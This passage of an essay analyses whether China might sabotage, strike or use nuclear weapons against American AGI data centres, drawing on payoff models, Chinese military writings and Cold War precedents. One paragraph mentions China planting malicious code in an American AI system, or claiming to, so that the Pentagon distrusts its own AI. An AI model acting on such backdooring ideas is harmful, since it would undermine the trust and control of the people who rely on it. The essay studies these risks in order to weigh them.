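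They add that better protection against hackers and saboteurs would take away a rival's milder options and could leave only missile strikes. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want data centres to have the highest level of cybersecurity, and should want them built in remote places where sabotage would kill fewer people.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI. They also mention AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a race between the US and China without endorsing one. A scenario can show how such events might fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will happen.

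The same two authors, writing with a third, are more doubtful about war in the most recent of these works, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think a government might take the risk if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

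Rendall and his co-authors also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the tension there and make a crisis more likely to turn into war. This may be the most plausible route to an attack on American data centres, because Beijing would not have to start a war over AI. Delaney notes that such attacks would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

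### Racing despite the danger

The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) seems to support the prediction, but it is about two countries that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader wins a prize V while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and both countries lose D.

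- Leader's expected payoff: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower's expected payoff: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe. Suppose π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. Each country prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". With a prize of 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so both rush to take the smaller loss. Doubling D increases both losses but still leaves the leader 20 ahead.

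The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, neither country would suffer the catastrophe, and the cancellation would disappear. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and supports this mainly with American examples, such as OpenAI disbanding a safety team.

In Tan's model, countries cannot attack each other. A country that is behind and learns that its rival has nearly finished rushes out its own unsafe AGI in self-defence. Applied to China, the model predicts that Chinese laboratories would act recklessly, not that China would attack American ones. Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff suggests that the decision to attack would work differently. A country can avoid nuclear war by not striking first, so, unlike in the model, the cost of disaster does not cancel out of its decision, and a higher cost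 makes a strike less attractive. China could likewise avoid American retaliation for an attack on data centres by not attacking them.

### What Beijing would have to believe

The prediction that China would deliberately escalate to save its deterrent needs five premises:

1. Beijing sees the American lead coming.
2. It believes the lead would cancel China's nuclear deterrent.
3. It sees a closing window, after which it could no longer act.
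4. It believes escalation would stop the lead.
5. It prefers the costs of escalating to the costs of waiting.

China would probably notice a large American project. Katzke and Futerman list energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers as signs that are hard to hide, and Delaney doubts that American laboratories are secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. China would find it harder to judge what the project could achieve. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If those sceptics were wrong, the system's abilities could surprise Beijing even if it knew what the Americans were building.

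The claim about the deterrent is the most contested. Delaney expects even an early superintelligence to struggle to defeat it, because a country can isolate its nuclear command network from outside connections, and a scheme such as using tiny drones to jam missile launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), similarly argues that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike. Rendall and his co-authors, who report Fearon's argument, reply that people trying to predict what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence in either direction, including a Chinese leader's certainty that the deterrent is doomed.

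Beijing might also attack for a reason unrelated to its deterrent. If it thought the United States was about to lose control of a superintelligence, it might want to stop the Americans even if every Chinese missile were safe. China would then also have to stop its own work on superintelligence, or it would recreate the danger it had attacked to prevent.

The window would close quickly if AI systems sped up AI research and the leader used its new systems to protect its data centres and interfere with Chinese ones. It would close more slowly if the leader still had to build weapons. If that took two to five years, as Pimpale estimates, China could use the time to dig tunnels and build missiles, which would be far less dangerous than attacking the United States.

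All five premises have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. They probably aren't independent, since a government that expected to lose its deterrent would be more likely to believe it was running out of time to act and to accept terrible losses. The combined chance would then be higher than 33%.

### When would escalation pay?

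A simple inequality shows how the last few premises interact. Let q be the chance that the American lead disarms China, L the loss if it does, s the chance that escalation prevents this, and C the expected cost of escalating, including any American retaliation. Waiting costs q × L on average. Escalating costs C, plus (1 − s) × q × L because it may fail. Escalation is therefore better than waiting only if:

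s × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100 and s is 0.3. If Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the lead will disarm it, escalation is worthwhile only if it does China less than 6 units of harm. If Beijing thinks the chance is 80%, the threshold rises to 24. A change in belief can quadruple the harm China would accept, even if the technology has not changed.

The answer also depends on which kind of escalation is meant. The values of s and C below are invented for illustration.

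| Variant | Chance it works (s) | Cost (C) | Net gain if q = 0.2 | Net gain if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.1 | 1 | +1 | +7 |
| Conventional strikes | 0.3 | 15 | −9 | +9 |
| Nuclear threats | 0.2 | 10 | −6 | +6 |
| Nuclear use | 0.6 | 70 | −58 | −22 |

With these numbers, sabotage is worthwhile even for a government that is only mildly worried. Conventional strikes and nuclear threats are worthwhile only for one that is very worried, and nuclear use is not worthwhile for either. With a downside of 70, nuclear use would be worthwhile only if s × q exceeded 0.7, for example if Beijing were about 84% sure both that the lead would disarm it and that a nuclear attack would prevent this.

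An option whose expected harm exceeds L is not worth choosing, whatever the values of s and q. By this reasoning, Beijing would never choose to use nuclear weapons if it expected a nuclear war to be worse than being disarmed. It might choose to if its leaders considered the fall of the Communist Party a greater loss than the destruction of several cities. They could also misjudge the odds, or start with sabotage and lose control of what followed.

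L may also be smaller than it seems. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets the United States win from one that lets it win with negligible harm to itself. If it had only the first kind, Washington might decide that crushing China was not worth the lost trade or the risk to American cities from any surviving warheads.

### Objections and replies

Beijing might never know when to act, because AI improves gradually and the United States could keep adding computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and that China could reveal its limits by starting with hacking and minor sabotage. This works better for mild measures than for severe ones, because a government acting on a guess can stop its sabotage if it was wrong but can't take back a missile strike.

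Uncertainty can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose Beijing thinks q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.8, and that an attack would have a 30% chance of working but bring a loss of 10 either way. Attacking now would produce an average net gain of 2.75. If Beijing could learn the true value of q by waiting a year, it could attack only if q was 0.8. Even if the chance of success had fallen to 20% by then, the average net gain would be 3, slightly better than attacking at once. If it had fallen to 10%, a later attack would bring a net loss on average, so Beijing would do better to attack now. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* likewise concludes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

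An attack might also fail to end the American lead. The United States could move its computers underground or train AI across many scattered sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for reaching today's frontier, so attacks could slow progress for a while but probably not halt it. Delaney replies that computing is still very concentrated, and that hardening or dispersing it would take the United States a lot of time and money. China could also plant malicious code in an American system, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the Pentagon unsure whether to trust its own AI.

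Both sides of this argument could be right, but a delay helps China only if it can use the time to catch up, strengthen its nuclear force or negotiate a joint slowdown. A six-month delay followed by an intense American programme in hardened bunkers might leave China worse off.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a limited attack might stay limited, even though the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, because Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war. This is plausible for hacking, which governments already tolerate to some extent, but much less plausible for missile strikes on Virginia or Texas, because a president who accepted them would invite more.

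Rendall and his co-authors cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, since the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. He also had photographs of the missiles, a clear demand that Moscow could meet by shipping them home, and a far larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union. China would have the smaller arsenal, and it could not easily check whether the Americans had stopped training an AI system. The crisis is evidence that leaders will sometimes risk nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power, but not that they will attack a stronger nuclear power to do it.

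Finally, China may have better ways to catch up, such as stealing an American model or training its own on the outputs of a publicly available one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think laboratories are unlikely to become secure enough soon to rule out theft by a capable state. They also suspect that military dominance would require a very large lead, not just one generation of AI. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for Washington, since China can keep pace if espionage works and may turn to force if it doesn't. Delaney notes that a stolen model may not be enough, because China has less computing power to run it on. Even so, a government that could nearly catch up through theft would have little reason to start a war.

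### How likely is an attack, and by whom?

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens. The first two give a 42% chance that China causes such a delay, whether by hacking or by military attack. Delaney considers hacking far more likely than missile strikes or nuclear use.

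*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, examines preventive war more directly. It sets out the variables that shape the risk and applies them to the development of AGI. It considers whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Either motive could apply to countries other than China. If the United States developed AGI first, it might attack to keep others from following, because it would know what AGI was worth and might feel strong enough to stop them.

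Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, infers from a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that explaining AGI to governments could make an attack more likely, because the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. American officials and executives who promise that AI will bring lasting military supremacy may be raising Beijing's estimate of q, whether or not they are right.

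The United States could try to reduce the risk of escalation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how Washington could credibly commit not to "trample" its rivals after gaining a decisive lead. This would be hard if they were already sure that the United States would gain such a lead and use it against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats it as more realistic that they would still be uncertain, in which case modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. Delaney raises the possibility of building American AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to create a successor without that safeguard. Washington may not want to accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would need some way to verify that it had.

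## Do the Chinese writings support that prediction?

Western predictions of escalation are based on how great powers in general might behave, so Chinese writing offers a partial check on them. Many Chinese authors believe that American technology is making China's nuclear force easier to destroy. Far fewer write about AGI, and the best-known military article on it does not propose attacking a country that is ahead in developing it.

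That article is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which filled a page of the PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng belong to the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu is a major general who designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. The Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) can also mean "general-purpose AI", so some Western analysts have read plans for ordinary industrial software as plans for AGI. Rong and Hu avoid the confusion by using the English abbreviation and describing a machine that is as intelligent as a person.

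Rong and Hu argue that AGI would favour the attacker so heavily that striking first would become the best defence, making war more likely. They end by urging readers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack using AGI. They present striking first as a danger, though the line could be quoted out of context as evidence of Chinese plans. They are also discussing armies that already have AGI weapons, not a laboratory that is about to build AGI. The article seems to have had little effect on later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems and using DeepSeek's models.

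### The five premises

Beijing would probably notice an American lead, and might even see one that didn't exist. Ding and Jiang follow American military AI closely enough to discuss the planned unmanned version of the B-21 bomber, and CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate such programmes. A lead in AGI would be harder to judge because the available measures conflict. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Yet Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. An official in Beijing could cite such figures to argue either that China is falling hopelessly behind or that it has nearly caught up.

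The premise that a lead in AI would cancel China's deterrent has more support, but it comes from texts on military AI, most of which claim only that AI would weaken the deterrent. In 2014 Cunningham and Fravel interviewed Chinese experts about American plans for fast, long-range conventional strikes. Most doubted that such weapons could disarm China, because the United States could not find all the hidden and mobile missiles. Some worried that they could if the United States ever combined them with missile defence and accurate enough intelligence. AI might supply that intelligence, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

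Rong and Hu ask whether AGI could become the "ultimate deterrent", as nuclear weapons did. They don't conclude that it would make nuclear weapons useless, and they warn that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an enemy. They note that many countries once expected too much of cyber weapons, though they think AGI will be far more disruptive.

The idea of a closing window does not fit Chinese writing well. Rong and Hu think AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which would give a country that lost the race a way back. However, they also expect AGI to improve quickly, and say that a much weaker side might get no chance to act. Ding and Jiang hope AI will let China "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), a common phrase for passing a rival while technology is changing. A government with that hope has reason to keep racing and little reason to start a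 war. It might lose that hope if American laboratories visibly extended their lead.

Neither pair of authors asks whether attacking data centres would stop American progress, but their views on technology suggest they would doubt it. Ding and Jiang argue that private companies now lead in AI, that competition pushes them to cut costs and sell widely, and that the technology's spread seems unavoidable. In an afterword to Rong and Hu's article, Ye Chaoyang writes that nobody can halt technological development. An officer who believed this would expect an attack to delay American progress at most.

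Chinese views of the dangers of escalation are ambiguous. Kaufman and Waidelich found that some authors think Washington is less willing than Beijing to accept losses in an Indo-Pacific conflict, which could make escalation seem less dangerous. This confidence probably depends on the fighting being near China, over something that matters more to Beijing. Washington would have more at stake in an attack on Texas. Chinese strategists also told Cunningham and Fravel that no dispute between the two countries would be important enough for either to risk nuclear war. They were not thinking of AGI, and a leader who saw it as a threat to the country's survival might disagree.

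The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that in an AGI race, losing sovereignty would seem worse than mutual destruction, so the threat of nuclear retaliation would no longer deter anyone. If Beijing took this view, even using nuclear weapons might look rational. But the argument depends on a winner-takes-all outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Rong and Hu's expectation that AGI will spread.

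### What do Chinese authors want to do?

Ding and Jiang offer the fullest recommendations on AI. They say China is already responding to the United States with more mobile and better hidden missiles, and with drones, electronic warfare and lasers that could weaken American surveillance and nuclear command. They want the PLA to use more AI, backed by better chips, networks and data storage. They expect AI in warning and command systems to give leaders more time and more accurate information.

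The rest of Ding and Jiang's advice is diplomatic. They want people to control every decision to use nuclear weapons, and suggest that China press all nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. They also propose that Beijing and Washington improve their hotlines, give notice of sensitive military operations, and promise not to interfere with AI in each other's nuclear systems. This last proposal suggests that they see interference with AI as a danger that both countries should limit, although the promise would not protect a commercial data centre in Virginia.

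Their advice on launch on warning conflicts with what the PLA appears to be building. In 2018, Shao Haizhen and Qi Fei, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, compared mobile launchers, silos, submarines and bombers by cost and effect. They found that mobile launchers suited a country that planned to absorb an attack before replying. Silos suited one that planned to strike first or launch on warning, because it could fire its missiles before the silos were hit. China began building its desert silos two years later, which is consistent with a move towards early warning counterstrike but does not prove it.

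Kaufman and Waidelich collected similar advice from writers concerned with American technology more broadly. It includes more warheads, quieter submarines, decoys, hypersonic weapons and better early warning. Hu Gaochen, a specialist in nuclear stability, also favours missile defences around the capital, command centres and missile sites. These defences would make retaliation more certain without protecting Chinese cities from an American reply.

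Some of this advice could justify a very large force. At an unofficial dialogue, a Chinese participant said that China should have 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors. China would need 144 missiles if the United States had 44 interceptors, and 2,100 if it built 2,000. Such a rule leads to an arms race, which is costly and dangerous, but it gives Beijing a way to respond to American progress without attacking.

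Kaufman and Waidelich list recommendations from four dozen texts, and none is to attack or sabotage American AI. Ding and Jiang don't propose it either, nor do Rong and Hu. Two other military authors come closer. Luo Xi of the Academy of Military Sciences suggested in 2018 that China could attack American satellites first if an American nuclear strike seemed imminent, but that would be a pre-emptive attack rather than a preventive one. Hu Wenlong, of the same academy, wrote in 2016 that cyberattacks before a war could force an enemy to submit, so that China could "win without fighting". This resembles sabotage, but he was discussing coercion in general. The Western surveys could have missed a proposal to attack American laboratories.

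An American has publicly made an explicit proposal of this kind. In a 2026 study for CNAS, the think tank behind the 2022 war games, Stokes assumes that AGI will emerge and considers how it would affect competition with China. Stokes wrote that if China were about to reach AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese strategists who read this may start planning similar strikes on American data centres, or at least how to protect their own.

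### When might China drop no first use?

China's no-first-use pledge restricts only the use of nuclear weapons, so China could hack an American laboratory, or even bomb a data centre with conventional weapons, without breaking it.

China's no-first-use pledge officially has no exceptions. The longest list of possible exceptions is in *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 handbook for the Rocket Force's predecessor. In Cheng's summary, the list includes conventional attacks on nuclear or energy plants, political and economic centres or big cities, as well as invasion and threats to the regime. In such cases the handbook recommends "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", which means threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also reaffirms the pledge and leaves decisions to the highest command. Cheng infers that China might consider a threat compatible with the pledge as long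 as it did not carry the threat out. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the passage may be a bluff to deter conventional attacks.

A non-nuclear attack on China's nuclear force is the hardest case, because China might lose its ability to retaliate. Chinese experts told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided how to respond but would keep the decision secret. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the attack caused damage like that of a nuclear attack, for example by spreading radiation or destroying China's ability to strike back.

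Beijing may want this uncertainty. According to the Academy of Military Sciences' 2013 handbook, allowing "different people to speak with different voices" can sometimes deter better than a single message. A Chinese officer who questions the pledge in print might therefore be expressing real doubt or deliberately adding to American worries, and a foreign reader can't easily tell which.

Jiang Tianjiao's comments could mislead a foreign reader about the debate if quoted separately. In 2021 he wrote that a weaker country whose small arsenal was under conventional threat "may be forced" to adopt a first-use strategy. In the South China Morning Post's 2024 article *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach*, he saw little evidence that China's deterrence strategy, including no first use, had changed much. The statements are compatible because the first describes a possible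 response to pressure, not a change China had already made.

Pan Zhenqiang, a retired PLA major general, says that only a minority want to drop the no-first-use pledge, though they have gained some support from nationalists and within the PLA. Defenders of the pledge point out that Russia abandoned its own in 1993 and that did not stop NATO from expanding. Cheng also cites a finding that Rocket Force troops practice launching after an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and operating amid radioactive contamination. This training is consistent with the pledge, but the same troops could also launch first.

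Tong Zhao's *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives a practical reason for restraint. Beijing thinks its conventional forces are starting to surpass America's in East Asia, but expects the United States to keep the stronger nuclear force. Starting a nuclear exchange would therefore shift the war to the kind of fighting in which China is weaker. Song Minghang, a master's student in Shanghai, reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by working through a Chinese first strike. He estimated that missile defences would stop all but a few of the missiles, which overrates a system with 44 interceptors. He nonetheless wrote that any country in danger of extinction would abandon its doctrine and do what it had to. Cheng likewise thinks China's leaders would probably consider dropping the pledge if they faced an existential threat.

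The conditions that Chinese authors have discussed mainly involve an attack or an invasion. An American AGI programme would not meet most of them, because training a model in Texas damages nothing in China. The programme would come closer to meeting them if American agencies used the model to break into China's nuclear command network. Jiang has asked whether a cyberattack that disables a nuclear deterrent should count as the first blow in a nuclear war, and Chinese authors have not agreed on an answer.

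A threat to the regime is the condition that could most easily be extended to AGI. Zhao writes that American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 reminded Beijing that Washington still topples authoritarian governments, and that many Chinese strategists think it does so when the target is militarily weak. If American leaders announced that AGI would give them lasting supremacy, Xi might conclude that his government was next. This is an inference from Chinese fears about the regime, and none of these authors draws it.

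Zhao also reports American officials' fears that, in a regional war, China might test a nuclear weapon, fire one over the ocean, or explode one at high altitude to disable military equipment without killing anyone, and claim that none of this was first use. A high-altitude explosion is also one way China might try to wreck American computers. But Zhao is describing American fears, not a Chinese plan.

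### How did China and its rivals behave in the past?

For decades, China had a nuclear force that, in Wu Riqiang's judgment, might not have survived a first strike, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union or the United States to improve its odds.

This record counts against the idea that fear for the deterrent leads directly to war. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Chinese leaders in those years could expect their position to improve as their economy grew and their engineers developed mobile missiles. A leader who thought an American advantage would soon become permanent would have less reason to be patient. China also could not have ended the American or Soviet advantage by destroying a small set of targets, whereas today's largest AI data centres are few and easy to find.

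The United States faced a choice more like the one in the prediction when China was close to its first nuclear test. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint steps against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China carry out its test, which it did a month later, than launch an unprovoked attack. But they agreed to consider striking the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason.

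The United States held back even though it had overwhelming nuclear superiority and China could not have retaliated against American cities. Beijing would have far more to fear from attacking a stronger nuclear power. But the stakes differ. American planners were willing to wait because they thought a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, whereas the prediction of escalation depends on China expecting to lose everything. Johnson's exception for a war already under way is the most worrying part of the precedent, because a conflict over Taiwan could give Beijing a similar opportunity.

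In 1969 the threat came from the Soviet Union. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in a river on the border, and more fighting followed. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened in October. China's leaders left the capital and put the armed forces on alert in case the talks were a cover for an attack.

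China responded to the nuclear threat by dispersing, preparing and negotiating, and did not strike first even though its few missiles were very vulnerable. But the ambush shows that Beijing was willing to use limited force against a much stronger nuclear power, apparently to teach it a lesson, and that it could badly misjudge the reaction. That is a better precedent for sabotage that escalates further than Beijing intended than for a deliberate nuclear attack. China could also meet Moscow's demand by agreeing to talk, whereas an American AGI project might come with no demand, leaving Beijing without an obvious concession to offer.

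### How could nuclear war start without a decision to stop AGI?

Inadvertent escalation has much more support in the Chinese texts than a planned attack on American AI. The following hypothetical crisis needs no AGI, and nobody in it intends to start a nuclear war:

1. China and the United States are fighting over Taiwan. American forces use AI to find DF-26 launchers and destroy dozens. A few of the launchers carried nuclear warheads.
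2. Washington says that it hit them by mistake. Chinese officers suspect that the United States is using the conventional war to wear down their deterrent.
3. Beijing arms the missiles in its silos and prepares for an early warning counterstrike.
4. American jamming, aimed at Chinese air defences, also blinds a large warning radar. A Chinese satellite then detects a volley of conventional missiles from American warships.
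5. Software combines the satellite's report with the loss of the radar and concludes that a nuclear attack has probably begun. China's leaders have a few minutes to decide, and they launch.

The suspicion in the second step has a basis in the sources. One expert whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed imagined that the United States could keep making such "mistakes" until little of the deterrent was left. Cheng lists misreading a conventional strike among the main risks of an early warning counterstrike.

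Fear for the missiles affects how certain the leaders must be before they launch. Let r be the chance that the attack is real, W the extra harm to China from waiting if it is, and F the harm from launching by mistake. Launching looks better than waiting only if:

r × W > (1 − r) × F

If F is 100, the required certainty depends on how many missiles the leaders expect to survive.

| What leaders believe | Extra harm from waiting (W) | Certainty needed to launch |
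|---|---|---|
| Most of the missiles would survive an attack | 5 | 95% |
| Most of the missiles would not survive | 60 | 63% |

Suppose the leaders put the chance of an American nuclear strike that day at 1 in 100, and that the confusion of war produces a convincing false alarm on one day in 200. If their sensors never miss a real attack, an alarm has about a 67% chance of being real. The leaders would wait if they trusted their missiles to survive, and launch if they didn't. A 30-day war would have a 14% chance of producing at least one such false alarm. If the leaders had exaggerated American hostility, as in the earlier example, the alarm would be far less likely to be real than they believed.

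In this crisis, military AI finds the launchers, makes Chinese officers suspicious, and merges the sensor data. Chinese authors have discussed all three. A Chinese leader could reach the last step without having any opinion about AGI, or while believing that China was winning the AI race.

Chinese experts seem alert to some of these dangers and complacent about others. Kaufman and Waidelich found that many worry about missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but are confident that they can read American intentions. Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees dismissed the idea that an American conventional campaign could damage China's nuclear force by accident. If China's leaders agree, they would be more likely to interpret such damage as deliberate.

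Deliberate and inadvertent escalation could also combine. If China sabotaged an American data centre and the United States responded by attacking Chinese military networks, it might hit one that also carried nuclear orders. The sabotage would be a deliberate decision about AGI, but any nuclear use might result from fear and confusion several steps later.

### Could Beijing be keeping its plans secret?

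People who expect escalation can answer much of this evidence by pointing out that a government planning to sabotage or bomb American data centres would not announce it in a journal. The Johnson administration's discussions about attacking China stayed secret for decades, and Beijing has apparently kept its decision about conventional attacks on its nuclear force secret since at least 2014. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, has acknowledged that he cannot see into China's defence sector. Even Rong and Hu's article, which anyone could read, attracted almost no Western attention for a year.

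So silence is only weak evidence against such a plan. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing has one, and that a government with a plan would keep it out of print 95% of the time. Finding nothing in print should lower their estimate only to about 9.5%. The silence doesn't rule the plan out, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate either, so anyone who believes in the plan needs other evidence.

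Chinese views may also change quickly as AGI gets closer. In 2014, some of the experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed saw no need for a larger force, and others expected that China might eventually have 100 or 200 missiles able to reach the United States. The Pentagon now estimates that China has 400 intercontinental missiles. The experts were well informed about their specialty but did not foresee what their government would do within a decade. There is much less Chinese writing about AGI, and it is probably an even poorer guide to what Xi would decide in a crisis.

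Some kinds of escalation, such as a surprise cyberattack, depend on secrecy. But mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to deter, and China can't deter Washington with a threat Washington doesn't know about. If Beijing had adopted that strategy, it would have good reason to tell Washington, at least in private, before an American project got too far ahead to stop.
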